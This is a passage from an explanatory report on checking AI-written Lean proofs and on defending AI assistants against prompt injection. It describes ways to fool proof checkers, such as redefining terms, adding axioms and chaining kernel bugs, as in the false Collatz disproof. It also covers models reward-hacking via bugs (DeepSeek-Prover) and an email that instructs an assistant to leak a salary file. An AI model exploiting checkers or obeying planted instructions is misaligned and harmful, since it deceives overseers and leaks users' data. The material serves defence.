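The extra kernels became more important in 2026, after AI models proved very good at finding bugs in Lean's official one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Con-leche could still go wrong if the software that compiles it has a bug. Con-ron uses the same method in another programming language, Rust, and the same bug is very unlikely to occur in both. Claude wrote con-leche under human supervision, but nanoda and lean4lean also accepted the proof of the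 Riemann hypothesis, so the result does not depend on a checker that Claude wrote.

### How Comparator works

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built the tool *Comparator* to judge AI-written proofs in mathematics competitions. The user writes a challenge file containing the statement, with `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing proof, where the proof should be. The user also lists the permitted axioms, the assumptions that the solution may use without proving them. The solver sends a solution file with the same statement and an actual proof. Comparator then goes through five steps.

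1. It builds the challenge file in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
2. It does the same with the solution file.
3. It collects every definition that the challenge's statement depends on, and confirms that the solution contains exactly the same ones.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel, and through other kernels if the user wants.

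Without the third step, a solver could redefine "zeta function" as a function that is never zero. The hypothesis would then be trivially true, since there would be no zeros to check. Without the fourth, a solver could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and prove it in one line. Lean's three standard axioms are uncontroversial. One of them allows picking an element from any nonempty collection, which mathematicians do all the time.

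The sandbox is there because building a Lean file can run other code on the computer. Code in a hostile solution might rewrite the challenge, so that the user checks an easier statement than the one they wrote.

Comparator's makers list what the user must still assume. The challenge file and everything it imports must be trustworthy, and the user must not have compiled the solution, or any other suspicious file, on the same machine beforehand. The sandbox, operating system and hardware must work, and the user must run the check without administrator privileges. Lean's kernel must be correct or, if the user adds nanoda, at least one of the two must be. All of these assumptions concern the user's own equipment and habits, so the guarantee is the same even if the solver is careless, dishonest or a machine.

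The volunteers who checked Alpöge's proof reduced the list further. They ran the kernels on an exported copy, a 62-gigabyte file of plain data that cannot run code, so hidden instructions in the original modules could not interfere. Maier adds that somebody rebuilt the whole archive in a sandbox with no network access and got exactly the same export.

### The lines that a person has to read

No kernel can determine whether a statement means what mathematicians intend. For the Riemann hypothesis, a person has to read Mathlib's definition, which has five parts:

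| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or another negative even number, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

A number theorist who knows Lean can compare this with a textbook in a minute or two.

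The last condition, that s is not 1, was missing at first. Loeffler and Stoll call the episode "somewhat embarrassing" in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The zeta function has no value at 1, where the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. But functions with gaps are inconvenient to work with in Lean, so its users fill each gap with an arbitrary "junk value". By the same convention, 1/0 equals 0 in Lean.

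When Loeffler announced the first version, Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed the danger. If the junk value at 1 happened to be 0, then 1 would count as a zero of the function with real part 1, and Mathlib's "Riemann hypothesis" would be false for a reason that had nothing to do with primes. Nobody knew the junk value, because nobody had chosen it. Mathlib builds the zeta function in stages, and one stage subtracts 1/(1 − s), which at s = 1 is 1/0 and therefore 0. After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that the function's value at 1 came out as

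½(γ − log 4π) ≈ −0.98,

where γ ≈ 0.577 is a standard constant. It is not zero, so the original statement had been correct by luck. Loeffler and Stoll warned that an AI could one day exploit such an oversight, and that mathematicians might then believe it had settled a famous conjecture when it had only settled a much easier one.

The definition of the zeta function also had to be checked, since the statement depends on it. In their project, Loeffler and Stoll proved many known facts about Mathlib's version, including Euler's product over the primes and his formula ζ(2) = π²/6. A wrong definition would almost certainly have failed to satisfy one of these. People wrote the roughly 7,500 lines of code for this work, and other people reviewed them, well before Alpöge's proof existed.

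A sceptic who does not trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can now read a statement about divisors and logarithms instead. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with earlier Lean work to derive Robin's inequality: for every whole number n above 5040, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ × n × log(log n). Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that this inequality is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is.

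The statements about Dirichlet L-functions needed fresh reading because they came with the release, not from Mathlib. Small details matter in them. For example, they cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that some L-functions have a column of zeros with real part exactly 0, and including those would have made the statements false.

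Twenty or so lines are unusually few. Buzzard writes on Xena that stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, in Lean currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong list would be unlikely to have a proof. That is decent evidence, but much weaker than the evidence a kernel gives that the proof is correct.

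Some problems also leave part of the statement for the solver to fill in, and the solver can then satisfy the checker without answering the question. In an example from *Comparator*'s documentation, the solver must supply a statement that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The person asking wants "true" or "false", but the solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove in one step that it is equivalent to itself. This proof is valid but worthless, like answering the factoring task with 1 and 8051. The documentation therefore advises users to have such answers checked separately, possibly by a person.

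### Is a solved problem enough?

Many mathematicians would object that a true statement was never their main goal. On 11 September 2026, two months before Alpöge's release, Tao (2026) announced a joint declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned of a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

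The medallists accepted that AI could now solve important open problems. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), they objected that a solved problem is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until it was fit for a textbook. If companies use famous problems as benchmarks and solve them as fast as possible, the solutions may come without a new idea or this process of discussion and simplification. The medallists also complained that companies had rushed out some solutions without properly crediting earlier work.

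This is a problem of validity, as with essays. A solved problem used to be good evidence of new understanding. Lean's kernel makes the solution certain, but it doesn't restore the link between solving a problem and gaining new understanding. When Alpöge's proof was certified, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

One reply is that understanding can come after the proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already accept arguments too large for one person to absorb, such as the original classification of finite simple groups. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's proof, and he does not think this is necessarily a fault.

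Events since the release give this reply some support. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. Because the theorem statements were identical, the same challenge file could be reused, and nobody had to argue about whether the shorter proof still proved everything the original did.

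Other mathematicians have started to map the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and summarises it in three stages. The first and hardest stage establishes an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The second shows that a zero with real part greater than ½ would break this bound, so there are none. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function that pairs any nontrivial zero to the left of ½ with one to the right, so all nontrivial zeros must have real part exactly ½. The kernel has also checked the second and third stages separately, with the bound as an assumption, so a reader can study them before the first without worrying about whether the stages fit together.

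Masullo's draft shows the appeal of checking a proof by computer before people study it. Conrad spent months on the draft, and readers then reported problems in it. Anyone who studies Alpöge's computer-checked proof knows in advance that it holds.

A verified proof does not guarantee that an explanation of it is right. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results, on the equations of fluid flow, did not match the written proof, which the kernel had not checked. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to Alpöge's argument with the help of three AI models, and is open about how much is missing. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not fully prove any of them. People still have to read such a guide line by line, like any other mathematical text.

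A shorter proof also does little to address the medallists' concern about how people become mathematicians. Teachers set problems so that students develop by working on them, and a finished answer can't replace that work. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote out the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, took the differences between neighbours, and then the differences between those. After three rounds, only 6s remain. He discovered that repeating this with nth powers always leaves a single repeated number, 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n. He did not prove the theorem, but he says he learned a lot from the attempt.

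## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is about repeating one step on a positive whole number. If the number is even, you halve it, and if it is odd, you multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A disproof would have to show that some number never does, either because its sequence grows without limit or because it enters a loop that does not contain 1.

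On 25 July 2026, four months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. He had produced it with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains that the proof was wrong because it exploited a bug in the kernel. By one account, Kumar had found the bug and used it to publicise his company, which relies on a different checker that he had helped to write.

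On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, which should have no proof. This was more alarming than one wrong result, because anything follows from a contradiction. If Lean accepted a proof that 0 = 1, every number n would equal 0, because n = n × 1 = n × 0 = 0. The disproof therefore did not need to use any facts about Collatz sequences, and the same proof of `False` would have "proved" the conjecture just as easily.

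Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a postmortem on 1 August. The forum user skybrian quotes it at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report.

### How one file fooled two checkers

Lean's users can define new kinds of mathematical object, and the kernel has to check each definition. For some complicated definitions, the kernel generates a simpler version to work with. The kernel never checked any part of the original that the simpler version didn't use, so someone could put nonsense there. De Moura describes this as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

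People writing ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug by accident, because the part of Lean that reads source code checks the same part of the definition and rejects the error. An attacker had to use metaprogramming, which is code that builds Lean definitions, to send the definition straight to the kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Comparator, the tool for judging untrusted proofs, also failed to stop the attack because it relies on the same kernel by default.

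Nanoda did check the spot that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept one kind of malformed expression. Kumar's file had an expression of that kind in that spot, so the kernel never checked it and nanoda accepted it. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so the file fooled only people whose copy of nanoda was about a week old.

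Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested that several people found bugs at about the same time because models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

### How much a second checker helps

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one flawed proof in 1,000. If the flaws are honest mistakes and the checkers' errors are unrelated, both will accept the same flawed proof once in 1,000 × 1,000 cases, or once in a million. In general,

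P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

The second factor, the chance that checker B fails when checker A does, is 1 in 1,000 only if the failures are independent. If checker B also accepts a tenth of the proofs that checker A wrongly accepts, perhaps because one programmer copied from the other, both fail once in 10,000 cases.

An adversary who knows of a bug in each checker, and can trigger both with one file, will succeed every time. The rate of 1 in 1,000 doesn't apply here, because it describes how often a checker fails on ordinary mistakes. The risk depends instead on how likely it is that both checkers contain bugs the adversary can find.

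Suppose this chance is 20% for each checker, the bugs are unrelated, and one file can always combine them. The adversary then has a 4% chance of fooling two checkers and about a 1 in 16,000 chance of fooling six. If a better AI model raises the chance to 50% per checker, these figures rise to 25% and 1.6%. More checkers still help, but much less than the once-in-a-million calculation suggests, because a stronger adversary makes every checker easier to fool.

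In July, it was realistic to assume that one file could combine the bugs, because the kernel ignored the contents of one spot and an attacker could fill it with whatever another checker would wrongly accept. De Moura still concluded that checking with an independent kernel works, because Kumar's file needed two distinct bugs in two programs. But users have to keep both programs up to date.

A checker also has to be truly independent. Lean4lean, another of the kernels that later accepted the Riemann proof, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for handling these definitions was a translation of the official code.

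### Other kernel bugs found with AI

Kumar's bug was one of several that summer. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quotes de Moura's reaction: "This is going to keep happening." The table lists five bugs that could make the official kernel accept a contradiction, with details from Lean's release notes for July (Lean, 2026), August (Lean, 2026) and September (Lean, 2026).

| Fix first released | Who found the bug | Effect on other checks |
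|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator's recommended procedure was safe |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | An old version of nanoda accepted the false proof because of a different bug |
| 21 August | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda caught both of the attacks that an OpenAI agent wrote |
| 21 August | Selsam, with internal models | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
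| 21 August | Selsam, with internal models | Nanoda was safe because it does not use Lean's runtime software |

The fourth bug is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a second checker. In July, an attacker had to find a separate weakness in nanoda. In August, a false proof aimed at the official kernel also got past nanoda, although different people had written the two programs. Lean's developers believed that lean4lean did not have this bug. A different checker shared the official kernel's mistake each time, lean4lean in July and nanoda in August, which is a good reason to use more than two checkers.

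Selsam's three bugs all required a deliberately constructed input, so they were no threat to mathematicians checking their own work, but they mattered to anyone checking a stranger's proof. Other proof assistants have had such bugs. Machine Logic mentions Isabelle, an older system, and says someone could find another in it at any time.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel would not help a reader who misunderstands what it has checked. Kevin Buzzard gives an example on Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean as a statement about all "natural numbers" a, b and c. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that Lean statement is false.

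This mistake would at least be noticed when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier is more dangerous, because the easier statement will have a valid proof that every checker will accept. One of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard finds even that impressive, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily think the code proved the whole conjecture.

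Misstatements are common in the problem sets that developers use to test AI provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. Programs written to find typical mistakes produced 4,833 warnings, many of them about the junk values that Lean gives to meaningless calculations.

| Warning | Number | What can go wrong |
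|---|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 | In Lean, 2/0 = 0 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers | 796 | In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 |
| Function outside its usual range | 540 | In Lean, the real square root of −1 is 0 |
| Axiom or missing proof | 199 | A solver can cite the assumption instead of proving anything |
| Counterexample found | 79 | The statement is false |

In Lean, for instance, the equation (a − b) + b = a fails for the natural numbers a = 2 and b = 3, even though it looks obviously true. Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, so the left side is 3.

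A warning may be harmless, because the rest of a problem may rule out the bad case. For 398 of the findings, however, the programs proved that something was wrong, for example that the statement was false or that its conditions contradicted each other. Half of these were the 199 axioms and missing proofs, all in one benchmark, ProverBench. Several of the 13 versions also contain the same problems, so neither total can serve as an error rate.

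These defects distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two AI provers on 20 problems with proven defects. Neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the original problems, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores.

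Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to compare Lean statements with the original problems. On a set of 92 problems with known answers, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. An expert can use these warnings to choose where to look, and newer models may do better, but an expert still has to decide whether each statement matches the original problem.

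An AI prover sometimes reveals a mistake in the formal statement it was given. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and volunteers have translated many of them into Lean. Problem 124 is about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the Lean version on its own. Until then, nobody had noticed that this version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended.

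An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a useful warning sign, at least for a famous problem. If the version had been only slightly easier than the original, a long and difficult proof would have been expected and would not have raised suspicion.

### A bet on the next false proof

After Kumar's stunt, two specialists in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check software, bet $256 on whether an AI would produce a more convincing fake within a year. The fake has to be an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and draws attention on the Lean community's forum, for instance by claiming an important result. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on it, and the flaw must still go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be either a bug in Lean or a subtle misstatement. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

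The specialist who bet that this will happen also works in computer security. Their argument is that AI companies have a financial reason to want tasks that a computer can grade automatically, and Lean supplies an endless number of them. Reinforcement learning often produces reward hacking, and the specialist sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. It may already have happened, since outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's staff deliberately looked for all the bugs they reported or a model found some of them while trying to raise its score. In computer security, clever attackers also break assumptions that nobody thought to question. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program repeatedly reads memory cells to change data in nearby cells that it has no access to.

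The other specialist, who writes and reviews metaprogramming code for Mathlib, agrees that Lean has more bugs and that AI models will exploit some of them. The specialists disagree about how long an exploit could survive once experts start looking. Lean gives experts many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. If someone writes out the bad definition from Kumar's file as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel, and a programmer could automate this test for every definition in a file. Code that bypasses Lean's usual checks has to use a few distinctive commands, which a simple text search can often find. Experts can also safely examine an exported copy of the proof, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis.

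The main difficulty for this side of the bet is size: its supporter thinks people would quickly find an exploit in a short file, but worries about a small exploit in 100 million lines. Files that long are now plausible. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that people needed about 20 working years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, of about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI wrote its far longer proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

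Kumar's file doesn't settle the matter. Gopinathan published an explanation three days later, which is longer than 48 hours. But the specialist who expects a successful fake concedes that everyone who reviewed the file, and Claude, could see that it was cheating. A refutation of a famous conjecture by someone promoting another checker was also bound to attract more suspicion than a plausible theorem in a less famous field would.

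A misstatement may be the more likely way for the optimist to lose, and the optimist admits to having said little about it. The inspection tools are good at finding definitions that Lean should have rejected, but they can't detect a wrong definition that obeys all of Lean's rules. Someone who knows the mathematics would have to read it, which is hard when a statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions, as Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups does.

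The bet also depends on whether AI models will try to cheat without being told to. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had never seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts, in which people made their agents look sneaky. He is well placed to notice such attempts because he works on Lean's checkers and follows these bugs closely, but he cannot see everything that happens when companies train their models.

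An older case is nearly an exception. Until version 4.20.0, a bug outside the kernel let Lean's `apply?` command report success without a kernel-checked proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, relied on this bug. The model need not have planned a deception, because training that rewards every apparent success also rewards using such a bug.

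### More checkers, and one with its own proof

Lean's developers responded to the bugs by adding checks to the kernel that repeat some of its own work, so that a mistake in one place is more likely to cause an error in another. They also encouraged programmers to write more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection where anyone can compare checkers, had 36 by December. Kumar's trick is now a standing test there, *Test "nested-unused-param"* (Lean), so anyone writing a new checker can find out at once whether it makes the same mistake.

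Extra checkers and tests can only make an undiscovered bug less likely to matter. Breitner writes that the real solution was always a verified checker, one mathematically proven never to accept a false statement. Mario Carneiro had been working on such a proof for lean4lean for years, but it was still unfinished in the summer of 2026.

On 30 July, two days after Gopinathan's report, Breitner began a less ambitious project with Claude. He wanted a version of nanoda that would justify each step in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The program translated every Lean expression into a set. Whenever nanoda replaced one expression with another, the program had to prove that both stood for the same set. Whenever nanoda determined that an object had a certain type, the program had to prove that the object's set belonged to the type's set. This translation turns `False` into the empty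 set. A proof of `False` would therefore have to be a member of the empty set, which is impossible unless set theory contains a contradiction.

After a few weeks, the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too inefficient to be practical. Breitner abandoned it and later created con-leche. Its correctness proof covers the whole checker, so con-leche does not have to produce a new justification for every step. In Sutherland's quick run on the Riemann proof, it accepted 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations.

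Con-leche also addresses the possibility that Lean's logic itself contains a contradiction, which ordinary checkers cannot do. If it did, 36 flawless programs that followed its rules would all accept a false proof. The correctness proof rules this out "relative to set theory", in the words of the Lean and Mathlib communities, meaning as long as set theory is consistent.

Mathematicians have had to repair their foundations before, after Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1901 in the idea of a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Hales explains that this led to two solutions, the modern axioms of set theory and type theory. Lean is based on type theory. In 1997, Benjamin Werner showed how to translate between set theory and a close relative of Lean's logic, although the translation into set theory needs extra axioms about very large sets. Few mathematicians worry about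 the consistency of set theory, so this is a modest assumption.

The proof also describes con-leche's source code, while a computer runs a compiled version, and the two can differ. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug of this kind in Lean, which the security company Trail of Bits found with the help of GPT-5.6. When Lean was asked for one character at an extremely distant position in a text, the function's definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the entire original. Using both answers, Trail of Bits could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

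The false disproof relied on compiled code, not on a bug in the kernel. Lean adds an extra axiom to proofs that rely on compiled code, so anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen it. But con-leche is itself compiled. If its compiled code did not match its source code, the running program could accept a proof that the source code would reject, and listing the axioms would not reveal this. Con-ron, the related checker in Rust, makes such an error less likely to go unnoticed.

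Users also have to trust the program that exports the theorem's statement as data, and the computer that runs the checks. Some program also has to check con-leche's own correctness proof. A bug in that program could in principle make it accept a faulty proof, so the older kernels still matter. But this is a single proof, and people can examine it at leisure with every checker they have, instead of searching for new tricks in each proof that a stranger sends them.

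## AI assistants designed to withstand prompt injection

A file from a stranger can also mislead an AI assistant that only has to read it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's emails about a project and send the summary to Dana, the user's manager. One email, from an outsider, tells the assistant to forward the company's salary file to an outside address. The assistant can do this because the user's ordinary requests require it to read files and send email. If it follows the outsider's instruction, the salary file will have left the company before Dana opens the summary.

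In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in material an AI assistant reads, such as an email, to make the assistant follow the outsider's instructions. A student who cheats stands to gain from breaking the rules, but here the person who gains is the outsider. The user is honest, and the assistant is following instructions, as its developers trained it to do.

### Why a 99% filter is not enough

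Many developers try to detect prompt injection by filtering emails before the assistant reads them. If a filter catches 99% of hostile messages, and each message's chance of getting through is independent, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 messages, the chance is above 99%. Deterrence hardly helps, because sending another email costs almost nothing and the sender of a blocked one rarely faces a penalty.

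Repeated attempts at prompt injection are not independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in a coding test with attackers who adapted. The attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded in 38% of cases after ten and over 99% after a hundred, so some targets evidently resist nearly every attack. Even so, the single-attempt rate is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

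Attackers succeed more often when they study the defence. Narisetty and colleagues also describe work by Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks against twelve published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

### How databases solved a similar problem

Websites once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. A site would build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, as in "find the orders of customer ___". A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could make the database run it, and so read or change every record.

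Parameterised queries solved the problem of SQL injection. The developer sends the database a command with a gap for the visitor's text, and the database works out the command's structure before filling the gap. If a visitor types a command into a name field, the database treats it as a name. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writes that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that structural changes succeeded where detection failed.

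David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published the article in December 2025 to warn developers not to expect the same cure for prompt injection as for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give the user's words priority, but this only makes a mistake less likely. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

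Designers should expect some injections to succeed, and use ordinary software outside the model to limit the damage. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant that has read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do, so it could not forward a confidential salary file. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

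Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the assistant from sending Dana her summary, because the assistant has to read the stranger's email to write it. A useful assistant needs a way to read the email without losing the ability to act.

### How CaMeL handles the email

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed a way to do this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, splits the assistant into two language models and an ordinary program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For Dana's summary, the plan might look like this:

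```
emails = search_email("Project X", days=7)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(to="dana@example.com", body=summary)
```

The privileged model finishes the plan before anything opens an email, so the outsider's words cannot influence the plan. The ordinary program, called the interpreter, then runs the plan line by line. At the second line, it gives the emails to the quarantined model, which can read text but has no tools. If that model follows the planted instruction, it can only write something strange in the summary. No line of the plan opens the salary file, so the file stays where it is even if nobody recognises the email as hostile.

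A fixed plan does not protect the data used to carry it out. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a contract to the address that a supplier gave in a recent email. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and text planted by an attacker could make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then send the contract to the attacker, even though the plan had not changed.

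For this reason the interpreter tags every value with its source and permitted readers, and the tags follow the value through later steps. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies rules written as short Python functions. If a rule allows a contract to go only to its permitted readers, the attacker's address fails the check. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as its example of what CaMeL blocks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an address extracted from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted tag.

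The same check covers a gap in ordinary sandboxing. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a hijacked assistant can still send secrets in a plausible message if its sandbox permits any email.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office software, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. Narisetty and colleagues report that in Debenedetti's own tests with OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. None of the injections CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it processed about 2.8 times as much text as the undefended assistant.

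In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) later ran CaMeL with five cheaper models on the 57 banking, Slack and travel tasks. The table shows how many tasks each model completed without an attack, and how often AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0% |
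| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks here too, but task completion fell by 25 to 51 percentage points, compared with 7 in the original result. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's performance loss on AgentDojo comparatively modest, which fits the original result much better than these newer ones. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference, because the privileged model has to write a working program for data it will never see, and o3 was built for that kind of reasoning. Ma and colleagues also left out the office tasks, most of which an assistant can plan in advance.

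*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also much slower than filters or warnings in the prompt, because it has to write a program, run it, rewrite it after errors and call the quarantined model.

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the standard attack almost completely on its own, so adding CaMeL did not improve security in this test, and it lowered the percentage of tasks completed by 30 points. But AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed text that has been public for years, and a model can learn to ignore it without becoming safe against new attacks.

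### FIDES and restricted answers

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also tags data. Its planner chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, as most assistants do, instead of writing the whole plan in advance. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. It can also open the variable, but then FIDES treats all its later decisions as untrusted, and the rules block consequential actions such as payments.

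Tags combine by fixed rules. If a summary draws on one document that Ann, Ben and Cara may read and another that Ben, Cara and Dev may read, only Ben and Cara may read the summary. For trustworthiness, the summary's tag includes everyone who could have altered either document, because any of them could have influenced the summary.

FIDES can also query a quarantined model and restrict the form of its answer. Suppose the user wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. For the first step, the planner receives only a yes or no. An attacker may force the wrong answer, but cannot fit a new instruction into a single bit. A second query stores the date and participants in a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading. At worst, the attacker gets a bogus meeting added to the calendar.

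In tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary assistant. With its rules switched off, 21 succeeded against FIDES, because the planner could still open a variable and follow instructions it found there. With the rules on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes, but Costa and colleagues read them and judged them harmless or wrongly scored. Some of CaMeL's few failures may also have been harmless or wrongly scored, since they all came from the travel tasks, where Costa and colleagues dismissed every success recorded against an assistant with rules.

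Averaged over the four simulated environments, the ordinary assistant completed 84% of its tasks when nobody attacked. Adding the rules cut this to 42%, while FIDES with the same rules completed 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, that 8-point lead doubled. Many of the failures were by design. For example, several banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

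### Simpler patterns for narrower assistants

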